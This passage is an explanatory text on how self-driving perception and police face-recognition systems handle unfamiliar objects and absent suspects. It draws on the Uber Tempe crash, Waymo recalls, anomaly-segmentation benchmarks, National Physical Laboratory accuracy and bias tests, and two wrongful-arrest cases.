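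Labels matter most in prediction, because cars, cyclists and pedestrians move differently. Many systems use an object's label to assign it a likely goal, such as following the lane if it is a car. A wrong label can therefore make the system predict the wrong path, even if the sensors measured the object's position perfectly.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the road was dry and lit, the system reported no sensor failure, and Uber's test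 cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

Uber's software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. Three of its rules mattered that night:

- When an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path.
- An "other" object had no goal. The software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.
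- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either, although the software might predict a crossing from her speed if it kept labelling her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
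| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognises an emergency but holds back braking |
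| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator takes the wheel |

Radar and lidar had both detected her when the car was roughly 100 m away, so the sensors had worked. But each time the software changed her label, it discarded her movement history and predicted that she would stay where she was. Whenever a label lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles there. It didn't predict that she would cross the car's lane until 1.2 seconds before impact.

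At 1.5 seconds, the software mistook her for a stationary unknown object, so it planned to pass on her right. But she was walking from left to right, so the plan steered the car towards the place she was about to reach. Within 0.3 seconds the plan was no longer possible. The car had slowed slightly before then only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

The NTSB concluded that the system never labelled her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and its design did not allow for people doing that.

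When the software finally recognised an emergency, it held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software also limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and could increase it by no more than 5 m/s² each second. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car needed about 42 m to stop within those limits, and it had about 48 m left at 2.5 seconds before impact but only about 22 m at 1.2 seconds. If the software could not avoid a collision within the limits, it did not brake hard even to reduce the impact. Police found that the SUV could brake at an average of 0.92 g, which would have stopped it in about 21 m once the brakes were fully on. Hard braking at 1.2 seconds would at least have made the impact much slower.

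The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and removed the one-second delay. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* includes Uber's simulation of the crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognised the pedestrian 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran the simulation itself. The new version also contained other changes, so the result doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

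Uber's system could label an object "unknown", which closed-set recognition cannot do. The label helped little because later steps treated unknown objects as stationary. A buyer should therefore ask whether a system has such a label and what its planner does with objects given that label.

### One network from camera to steering

Engineers wrote the rules that discarded the record of the pedestrian's movement. A developer can avoid such rules by training a single network that takes camera images and returns steering commands or, more often, a path for the next few seconds. The network learns from recordings of human drivers until its paths resemble theirs. It does not have to label an object "vehicle" or "bicycle", so a change of label can't erase information about how the object has moved, provided the network receives several successive frames.

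Recordings of careful drivers, however, contain few last-second escapes. A network can also copy the wrong cue. If human drivers usually brake when the car ahead shows its brake lights, the network may respond to the lights rather than to the pedestrian who made both drivers slow down. Errors can also build up. A car that drifts 30 cm off course gets a view that may be rare in the recordings, which makes another error more likely. Developers can reduce this problem by training the network in simulation, where it has to deal with the results of its own driving.

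Mistakes are also harder to investigate when a single network turns pictures into steering, because it may have only internal numbers in between. The NTSB could compile its timeline because Uber's software stored a label and a predicted path at each step. Many developers therefore train single networks to report objects and predicted paths too. A buyer should ask whether the driving depends on these reports, because a network could show a pedestrian on the dashboard while using other information to steer.

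Some recent driving models, such as Nvidia's Alpamayo and Waymo's research model EMMA, build on vision-language models and can output written reasoning along with a path. Words can describe combinations that no fixed list contains, so such a model can write "a woman is pushing a bicycle across the road" without having a category for someone pushing a bicycle.

But a plausible explanation is weak evidence of what caused the steering. Zou and Marttinen found that a model's text can contradict the information inside the model. Testers can edit the written reason, or remove the person from the picture, and check whether the path changes. Emergency braking also needs a faster method than writing an explanation first, because a car at 45 mph travels 2 m every tenth of a second.

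### Avoiding an object without a name

An *occupancy map* divides the space around the car into small boxes and estimates how likely each box is to contain something solid. The planner can then keep clear of full boxes whatever is in them. In the classic method, each sensor reading changes the odds that a box is full:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the reading if the box is full ÷ chance of the reading if it is empty)

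Suppose the odds that a box is full start even, and a laser reflection is four times as likely from a full box as from an empty one. One reflection raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. A second raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%, and a third to 64 to 1, or 98%. Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if the errors in the readings are independent. Three reflections from the same cloud of steam may all be misleading for the same reason, and the car may then brake for an obstacle that isn't there.

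Newer occupancy networks estimate the boxes directly from camera images, and some also estimate how the contents are moving. Developers often train them with lidar measurements as the correct answers, so these networks also have a training distribution. MonoDepth, the depth network in the previous section, had no list of categories but still showed flat road where a fridge stood, so a network that doesn't name objects still needs testing on unfamiliar ones.

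Lidar and radar rely less on training to measure distance. Lidar times a pulse of light, so an object that reflects enough of it produces a return even if no training picture showed anything similar. Radar uses radio waves and can also measure speed directly, but only towards or away from the sensor, so it captures little of the movement of a person crossing straight ahead. Radar also gets returns from bridges, signs and drain covers, and engineers who filter out stationary returns to avoid false alarms may filter out a stopped vehicle too.

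A third approach is to train the detector to recognise a generic class such as "obstacle" from examples of many different things. As the Tempe crash showed, this works only if the tracker keeps a record of the object's past motion and the planner allows that the object may move.

Self-driving vehicles have also hit stationary objects. Before the Tempe crash, one of Uber's test cars hit a bent bollard leaning into its lane from a bicycle lane. Waymo, whose robotaxis carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, recalled 1,212 vehicles in 2025 after minor crashes involving obstacles in the road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* (2026).

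A planner can't stop for everything. Plastic bags, steam and blowing leaves can all show up as occupied space on the map, and braking hard for them puts the traffic behind at risk. In the 18 months or so before the Tempe crash, another vehicle rear-ended the test car in 25 of the 37 recorded crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars. The NTSB did not attribute these crashes to unnecessary braking, but unnecessary braking could cause crashes of this kind. A maker therefore needs to publish its false alarms as well as the obstacles it avoided.

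### How well networks find unknown road objects

Researchers test how a network handles unfamiliar objects by using street pictures that contain things it never learned to label. A typical network learns 19 categories from Cityscapes, a collection of street pictures. It then scores each pixel in a test picture by how little the pixel resembles those categories. *SAFe* (2026) describes two parts of SegmentMeIfYouCan, a widely used test. AnomalyTrack has larger unknown objects anywhere in the scene, and ObstacleTrack has small ones on the road surface. Other researchers use Fishyscapes, which includes a set of pictures with small lost objects on the road, or RoadAnomaly, which has large and varied real obstacles.

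Papers commonly report the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the unknown pixels. They also report average precision, calculated here over pixels instead of boxes. A perfect detector would score 0 on the false positive rate and 100 on average precision.

*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an average precision of 92.83 and a false positive rate of 2.89% on AnomalyTrack. These scores are close to those of Maskomaly, an earlier method that also needs no extra training. The new method did better on the small hazards in ObstacleTrack, where it raised average precision by 4.68 points and cut the false positive rate by 2.43 points.

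At a false positive rate of 2.89%, the network wrongly flags about 58,000 pixels in a picture of 2,000 by 1,000 pixels if nearly all of them are ordinary. That is enough to fill a square of 240 pixels a side. Under the base-rate formula from the first section, 79% of the flagged pixels are correct if 10% of all pixels belong to unknown objects, but only 3% are correct if 0.1% do. Researchers choose test pictures because they contain strange objects, so the same network's average precision could be much lower on an ordinary journey.

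Pixel scores can also overstate a network's performance because large objects count for more. A network that outlines a nearby cow but misses three small boxes further away may still have caught most of the unknown pixels. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 2.3% on the Static part of Fishyscapes. On SegmentMeIfYouCan, its six scores for finding whole objects ranged from 48.7 to 73.4 out of 100. The two sets of results aren't exactly comparable because they come from different tests, but the object scores are more relevant to a planner, which has to avoid whole objects.

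OoDIS, another test that *SAFe* covers, adds labels for individual objects to the pictures from SegmentMeIfYouCan and one of the Fishyscapes sets. *ReinSeg* (2026) extends the task to three dimensions and combines several types of input. A product that relies on such a detector needs scores for detecting individual objects on the roads where it will be used, including in fog, which greatly increased one network's false alarms in the experiment by Schmidt and colleagues. It also needs braking tests, because a segmentation score doesn't measure whether the car stops.

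### Cameras alone or several sensors

Tesla relies on cameras for automated driving, while Waymo combines them with lidar and radar. One argument for using cameras alone is that people drive without lidar. Another is that road signs, traffic lights, lane markings and hand signals are designed to be seen. Cameras are also cheap enough to put on millions of cars, which can then supply training images from a wide range of places. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has also argued that extra sensors create conflicts, because the software has to choose which to use when their readings differ.

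The Tempe crash gives some support to the point about conflicts. Uber's software had a scheme for deciding which sensor took priority, but its label for the pedestrian still kept changing. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its self-driving system was active, because the two systems could conflict. According to Uber and Volvo, their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no rule for handling commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

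Before resuming road tests in December 2018, Uber resolved both conflicts by moving its radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority. This weakens the case against extra sensors, because the conflicts came from a particular design.

The case for using several kinds of sensor is that others can work where a camera struggles, especially in the dark or when judging distance. In Tempe, radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and lidar 5.2 seconds before. She became visible on the forward-facing cameras' videos only about 2 seconds before impact. The car travelled about 70 m between the radar detection and her appearance on video. However, the NTSB found that visibility at the site was considerably better than it appeared in one of those videos, so a better camera might have detected her earlier. The comparison also uses cameras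 from 2018.

More recently, Jiang and colleagues found scale errors in camera-based distance estimates. Those estimates used single pictures, whereas a car also gets information from several cameras and from its own movement, so the failure rates do not predict how often a camera-only car misjudges distance. Lidar can also miss some materials, such as glass.

Supporters of using several sensors sometimes multiply the sensors' failure rates, which is valid only if the failures are independent. If a camera system and a lidar system each miss one obstacle in 1,000, both would then miss the same obstacle only once in a million. Heavy fog or shared software can affect both at once. In Tempe, radar and lidar both worked, but their detections went through the same faulty prediction step.

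Extra sensors are most convincing when each can trigger braking before the system has identified the object. A maker that uses only cameras needs especially strong evidence that its vehicles cope with darkness, glare and unfamiliar objects, because they have no separate measurement of distance. Fleet-wide crash records are also relevant, but they are hard to compare fairly and need separate treatment.

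### Two recalls, two kinds of failure

Waymo recalled its robotaxis twice in the first half of 2026 for problems that a distance sensor alone could not have solved. The table draws on Waymo's filings with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator: *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

| | 26E035: construction zones | 26E026: flooded roads |
|---|---|---|
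| Events | Phoenix: one on 11 April and five on 19 April. San Francisco Bay Area: seven cars on 18 May | One empty car on 20 April |
| Decision to recall | 8 June | 24 April |
| Vehicles recalled | 3,871 | 3,791 |
| Interim limits | Restrictions on freeway driving | No driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads |
| Remedy | New software, on all driverless vehicles by 29 June | Still in development on 6 May |

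The number of vehicles in a recall doesn't show how many went wrong. Waymo recalled every vehicle with the affected software and driving abilities, but the construction filing describes only 13 entries into closed areas and mentions other events without giving their number.

In Phoenix, Waymo's cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. In the Bay Area, its cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. An occupancy map might not have helped, because a closed lane can be empty. The cones were familiar objects, but the software also had to interpret a row of them as a lane closure.

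Recognition and ranking are hard to separate because a planner often combines them. Suppose it multiplies the probability of a hazard by a penalty and chooses the path with the lowest score. If it puts the probability of a closed lane at 0.3 and the penalty at 20, entering the lane scores 6. If staying near a swerving lorry scores 10, the car enters the closed lane. Better recognition could raise the probability to 0.6, or a different ranking could double the penalty, and either would raise the score to 12 and keep the car out. The numbers are invented, and Waymo has not published its formula, but the example shows why Waymo's remedy included both improved recognition and a higher priority for construction zones. The new software also slows the car when it detects that it may be in such a zone, so it can respond without being sure. Waymo also improved how it identifies planned construction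 in advance and expanded remote assistance.

In the flooding case, the car was on a road with a 40 mph speed limit when it detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. According to the Los Angeles Times, this happened in San Antonio during severe weather. An alarm for unfamiliar objects would have added little because the car had already detected the danger. Its response was wrong, but perception may have been part of the problem too. A camera captures only the surface of the water, and the car would presumably have stopped if it had established that the water was too deep.

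Waymo's interim limits narrowed the operational design domain, the conditions in which its cars are allowed to drive. On the day of the event, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from roads where they might meet the same situation. These limits can work quickly, but they depend on predicting where floods will occur, and they don't make the car able to stop for one. NHTSA required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

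The construction remedy reached the fleet faster. According to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026), Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June and announced on 30 July that its freeway service was returning, starting in Phoenix. By November, Waymo needed another recall for cars that could enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving. California's motor vehicle regulator had barred its cars from the state's freeways, citing three that entered construction zones in Burlingame on separate occasions and one that tried to get round a highway patrol car slowing the traffic, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. The June remedy had evidently not covered every kind of closure.

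Waymo filed a second recall at the same time, over how its cars behave at junctions where a person directs traffic. It covered 4,488 vehicles, Waymo's whole driverless fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo has not explained publicly which step failed. Testers can check for this weakness by hiding the officer for a second or two after the signal to stop and seeing whether the car stays still.

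## Searching for a face that may not be in the database

A face search is meant to suggest who someone is, whereas a car can brake for an obstacle without identifying it. Police submit a probe image, and the software ranks the faces in its gallery by how closely they resemble it. The right person can rank first only if the gallery contains their photograph, and police usually don't know whether it does.

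### From a photograph to a score

The software first finds the face in the picture and locates the eyes. It then typically rotates and scales the face to a standard position, and a network turns it into an embedding, the list of numbers described in the first section, which police documents tend to call a template. A mistake in an early step spoils the later ones. Staff at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, marked the eyes by hand in 28 pictures that had given odd results during tests for the laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). In some the software had not found the eyes, and in others a small second face in the background had caused a false match.

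A common way to compare two embeddings, *a* and *b*, is

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

Here *a* · *b* means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With embeddings of only two numbers, such as (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), the similarity is 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and vendors often convert the result to their own scale.

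The score measures resemblance, so a high score doesn't prove that two photographs show the same person. The laboratory's volunteers included a pair of identical twins, whose photographs scored about as high against each other as two photographs of one person normally do. The software never confused them, presumably because each twin's own photograph scored even higher. If the gallery had held only one of them, a search for the other would probably have returned the wrong twin.

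### One comparison or millions

A passport gate makes a *one-to-one* check. The traveller claims an identity, and the software compares one live picture with one stored picture, so it has only one chance to make a false match.

A *retrospective* search compares one probe image with every face in the gallery. British police run such searches on the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs, according to the journalists Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. A false match affects someone in the gallery, who may live hundreds of miles away and not know about the search. Officers can also search with a photograph they take of a person in front of them, retaking the picture if it is bad.

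In a *live* scan, a camera films everyone who walks past, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police want to find. The watchlist is much smaller than a national gallery, but every passer-by triggers a new search. A false alert mainly affects the passer-by, whom an officer may stop, though it can also wrongly record that the person on the watchlist was there.

### Somebody always comes top

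Whoever sets up a retrospective search can choose how many candidates it returns and the minimum score a candidate needs. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) calls a search without a minimum score "investigation" and a search with one "identification".

A search without a threshold is closed-set recognition. If an officer asks for the 20 most similar faces, the software returns 20 faces, even if the suspect is not in the gallery and all 20 are wrong. If the suspect is in the gallery, at least 19 are wrong unless the gallery has several pictures of the suspect.

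The National Physical Laboratory measured both situations for Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, the software used to search the Police National Database at the time. It photographed 401 volunteers and added their pictures to a gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs. In 3,513 searches for a volunteer whose picture was in the gallery, the software ranked the right person first 3,510 times. The laboratory then ran 3,914 searches with the volunteer's picture removed from the gallery.

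| Threshold | Person in the gallery: search finds them | Person absent: search returns someone else |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

The same software can therefore look nearly perfect or useless, depending on the threshold and on how often the suspect is in the gallery. A vendor that quotes only the middle column omits half of the result. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the setting used by British police found the right person in more than 99% of searches for people who were in the gallery. In the table, a rate that high requires a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where false candidates start to become common.

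### Larger galleries, more false matches

Let *f* be the chance that the software wrongly matches the probe with one particular stranger. The chance that it does not is 1 − *f*. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of getting through all *N* strangers in the gallery without a false match is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

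If *f* is one in a million and the gallery holds one million faces, the chance of no false match is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. At the same *f*, that chance would be 0.18% with 1,800 faces and above 99.99% with 12 million. To keep it down to 1% in a gallery of 19 million, *f* would have to be about one in 1.9 billion.

The same reasoning shows why test results do not apply to a bigger gallery. The Police National Database is roughly 106 times the size of the laboratory's gallery. If Cognitec's thresholds stayed the same, then by the formula the rate would rise from 0.2% to about 19% at a threshold of 0.85, and from 2.7% to about 94% at 0.80.

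Those two figures are probably too high, because the comparisons are not independent. Galleries often hold several pictures of one person (the laboratory's 180,000 pictures came from about 116,000 people), and a probe that resembles one of them will probably resemble the others. Faces also differ in how many lookalikes they have. Suppose half of all probes have an *f* of two in a million and the other half have almost none. The average is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one false match in a gallery of a million, averaged over all the probes, is about 43%, because the false matches are concentrated on the same people.

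The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) shows that false alerts can fall repeatedly on the same few people. The volunteers had each walked past police cameras about ten times. At a threshold of 55, the software raised seven false alerts in nearly 4,000 walks, and three people accounted for all seven. The published group rates imply that one Black woman set off five of them, on about half her walks, so the average rate greatly understates her risk of a false alert.

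The *average* number of false matches per search is *N* × *f*, whether or not the comparisons are independent. But *f* depends on who is in the gallery. Strangers of the same sex, age and ethnicity usually look more alike than random strangers, so a gallery full of people like the suspect produces more false matches than expected from an overall *f*.

### What "93 percent match" means

A percentage next to a face is a position on the vendor's scale, not the chance that both pictures show the same person. Cognitec's scores in the National Physical Laboratory's test were decimals below 1, while Idemia's scores in the laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) ran into the thousands. Idemia has been chosen to supply a new national matching service.

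With Idemia's software, two pictures of the same person scored between 3,981 and 18,922. When the person was absent from the gallery, the best wrong candidate scored between 1,077 and 3,051. If a vendor displayed these scores as percentages of the highest one, the weakest correct match would appear as 21% and the strongest wrong candidate as 16%. A "21% match" would then have been right every time in this test. Another vendor's "93% match" could be wrong most of the time, and users couldn't tell that from the percentage.

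Turning a score into the probability that a match is correct requires three figures: how often the right person reaches that score when they are in the gallery, how often a search for someone absent returns a stranger who reaches it, and how often the suspect is in the gallery at all. Testing provides the first two. At a threshold of 0.75, Cognitec's software found 99.5% of the people who were present and returned someone for 13.1% of those who were absent. By the base-rate formula from the first section, if half of all suspects are in the gallery, about 88% of the searches that return anyone have found the right person. If only one suspect in ten is in the gallery, the figure is about 46%.

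Police rarely know the third figure. It probably varies by crime, since someone with a long record is more likely to have a custody photograph than a first offender is.

### The latest results and the pictures behind them

NIST runs the best-known public comparison of face search software. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that its software came first in every category of mugshot search in the August 2026 results, including a search of 12 million people. It also reports over 40% fewer identification errors than its 2025 entry in searches of visa and border photographs. This is a vendor describing its own success, and a ranking does not measure how often the software will be wrong on a police force's own pictures. However, NIST ran the tests, and searching 12 million faces is demanding.

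The National Physical Laboratory results for Idemia's software are more informative because they include the errors. At any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981, the software found every volunteer who was in the gallery and returned nobody for those who were not. At a threshold of 1,000, it wrongly returned someone in every search for a person who was not in the gallery, so even very accurate software needs a sensible threshold.

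The perfect score may overstate how well the system would perform in use. The laboratory identified the best range of thresholds after seeing the results on these same pictures, so new pictures might not separate so cleanly. Also, as a rule of thumb, when a test finds no errors in *n* independent trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. For 3,914 searches, that is about one in 1,300. But the searches came from only 401 people, and if each person counts as one trial, the limit is closer to one in 130. Neither limit accounts for the move to a gallery a hundred times larger.

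The pictures matter at least as much. The volunteers' faces were about 200 pixels from eye to eye, and photographers using the official cameras retook shots that were blurred or showed closed eyes. Police probes often come from CCTV, where the face may be small, dark or turned away. NIST warned in 2020 that its low error rates came from "mostly excellent" mugshots, taken with an attendant present and a cooperative subject. In a later edition, NIST (2021) removed some images that should never have been in the test, such as side views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on the wall behind the subject. Every algorithm then missed fewer people. The correction was reasonable, but it shows that a published error rate depends on which pictures the testers keep.

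A poor picture usually lowers the right person's score, because it leaves less detail to compare. Strangers' scores can shift too, so a threshold chosen on good pictures may not suit poor ones. The laboratory notes that operators may need to adjust the threshold for image quality. Neither of its tests on still photographs gives error rates for grainy CCTV images. This is a serious gap, because much of the police's interest is in such images.

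### Error rates by sex, age and ethnicity

The laboratory's three tests used the same volunteers, and all showed differences between groups at some thresholds. The table shows how often the software wrongly matched people who were not in a gallery of about 180,000. The thresholds are on three unrelated scales. Each is lower than the best setting for its system, because differences are easier to measure when there are more errors. The columns are therefore useful for comparing groups but not products.

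| Group | Cognitec, stills, threshold 0.80 | Idemia, stills, threshold 2,010 | Corsight, live, threshold 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 5.9% | 0.75% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 6.7% | 0.67% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 9.1% | 5.02% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 3.6% | 1.76% |
| White women | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.00% |
| White men | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.23% |
| Everyone | 2.7% | 5.0% | 1.20% |

Black women had the highest rate in every test. The three tests do not independently confirm this, because the same 60 Black women took part in each, and a few of them with many lookalikes in the gallery could have raised all three rates. People aged 21 to 29 had the highest rate of any age group in each test (5.2%, 8.2% and 3.23%), and those over about 42 had the lowest (0.1%, 2.8% and 0.20%). For Idemia at this threshold, only the difference by age was statistically significant. Cognitec's differences were far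 larger, and those by sex, ethnicity and age were all significant.

A stricter threshold reduces false matches for everyone but causes more missed matches, which are also unevenly distributed across groups. At a threshold of 0.90, Cognitec's software made no false matches and found 98% of Asian, 91% of white and 87% of Black volunteers whose pictures were in the gallery.

Who wrongly appears on the candidate lists depends on whom the police search for as well as on the software, because most false candidates come from the same group as the probe. The laboratory recalculated its results as if the probes had the same mix of people as recent arrests. With a threshold of 0.70, Asian men made up 27% of the wrong people at the top of the list, although they accounted for about 7% of the arrests. For Black women the figures were 9% and about 1%. White men were still the largest group of wrong candidates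 at 29%, because they accounted for about 69% of the arrests.

According to Wilding and Boffey, police forces knew the system was biased and successfully lobbied to keep using it, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The complaint fits the threshold table, where a stricter setting loses some correct leads along with the false ones. But someone has to decide how many innocent people it is acceptable to list for one more correct lead, and that decision apparently received little outside scrutiny. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, wrote in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

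### Live scans on British streets

In the Corsight test, the software recognised the volunteers on 89% of their walks at a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used. With the full gallery of 180,000 faces as a watchlist, it falsely matched 0.17% of walks by people who were not on the list. The National Physical Laboratory estimated the rate for realistic watchlists by dividing that figure by 10 for 18,000 faces, which gave one in 5,700, and by 100 for 1,800 faces, which gave one in 57,000. About 38,000 people passed the cameras on Oxford Street in London during one eight-hour day of filming. At the estimated rates, the system would have produced about seven false alerts that day with the 18,000-face watchlist and fewer than one with the 1,800-face watchlist.

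Police guidance suggests fewer than one false alert per 1,000 people in most operations. At a threshold of 50 with 18,000 faces, the estimated rate for Black women was about one in 375, so the laboratory judged that setting inequitable. At 55 it judged the system equitable because the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. It also points out that seven false alerts are too few to reveal such differences, so this result doesn't show that the groups' rates are equal. Recognition also varied by location, from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on a day at Piccadilly Circus, though the mix of volunteers changed too.

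In 2024–25, London's Metropolitan Police received 2,077 alerts from live face scans, of which 2,067 were correct, and made 962 arrests as a result, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Only 0.0003% of the faces scanned produced a false alert. That implies the police scanned about 3.3 million faces and the software correctly matched roughly one in 1,600 to a watchlist. With correct matches this rare, 99.5% of alerts were correct only because false matches were far rarer still, at about one in 330,000 faces.

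These figures leave out the people on a watchlist who walked past without an alert. Nobody can count them in a crowd, which is why the laboratory used volunteers. The volunteers were told not to look down at their phones in front of the camera, but a wanted person who knows about the camera can do so. The London figure for false alerts is also an average, so it may include people whom officers stopped more than once.

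### Two arrests after a face search

In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. Nine months later, deputies arrested Robert Dillon, a self-employed crabber from Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. Prosecutors later dropped the charge, and Dillon is suing. The account below comes from his *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), so its criticisms of the police are allegations. Jacksonville Today (2026) reports that Jacksonville Beach police, on their lawyer's advice, declined to comment and that two sheriffs' offices did not respond.

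An officer used his phone to take poor-quality photographs of a computer screen showing the CCTV footage. In them, the suspect's face was turned and partly in shadow. Dillon believes the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched with these photographs rather than with a copy of the video.

A sergeant there reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features". He allegedly did not disclose how many candidates the search had returned, how the others had scored or how poor the picture was. It is also unclear whether the real suspect was in the gallery. Florida's main police face database held over 38.5 million images in 2022. Even with an *f* of one in a million, a gallery of that size would contain about 38 false matches for an average probe. The software may have returned the closest face it had, as a search without a threshold does. Without the full list of candidates, outsiders can't tell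 how badly it performed.

The "93%" then went into the application for an arrest warrant, and Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reported it as "93 percent confidence", a reading the score does not support.

The remaining failures in Dillon's account belong to the police:

- The restaurant's manager had described the suspect as a regular customer. The warrant application mentioned neither this nor how far away Dillon lived.
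- Dillon told the investigating officer by phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The officer did not record the call.
- A search of number-plate cameras for three days around the incident found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county. The application left that out too.
- The suspect seemed to have ordered online or through an app, but the police never asked for the order records.

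The officer did have a witness, the manager, who picked Dillon from six photographs and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". Her choice added much less evidence than it seemed to, because the software had already selected Dillon for his resemblance to the man in the footage. The other five photographs showed people who resembled Dillon. A witness who remembered the real man would naturally choose the closest likeness, whether or not his photograph was included. Treating the two identifications as independent is the same error as multiplying the failure rates of two car sensors that fail together.

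In the second case, someone with a fake military ID withdrew thousands of dollars from a bank in Fargo, North Dakota, in April and May 2025. Police charged Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee who said she had never been to North Dakota. She spent more than five months in custody. According to The Jerusalem Post, prosecutors dismissed the charges on 23 December 2025 "without prejudice", which means they can bring them again, and she was released the next day. The newspaper names Clearview AI as the supplier of the face recognition software.

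The software may have had little to do with the worst mistake in this case. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were working on a similar fraud, searched with the photograph on a fake ID and passed on Lipps's name as a possible suspect. Fargo's police chief admitted that his detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance photographs of the woman at the bank, KION reported. According to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*, he said they had also assumed that the ID in West Fargo's case was the one used in theirs.

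The photograph on a fake ID may not show the person carrying it. If the forger used somebody else's picture, even a correct match would have led to the wrong woman. News reports call the match a misidentification, but these police accounts do not establish whether the software made an error.

A Fargo detective checked the match by comparing the surveillance video with Lipps's driving licence photograph and social media accounts, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). As with Dillon's line-up, this only checked again whether the faces looked alike, when the software had already compared the faces. Evidence of where Lipps had been in April and May would have tested the match properly. After police finally submitted all the surveillance photographs, other people came to their attention, the chief said in KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela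 Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*. He had earlier said he didn't know what involvement, if any, Lipps had, according to WDAY Radio's *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation*.

### How strong is the police case?

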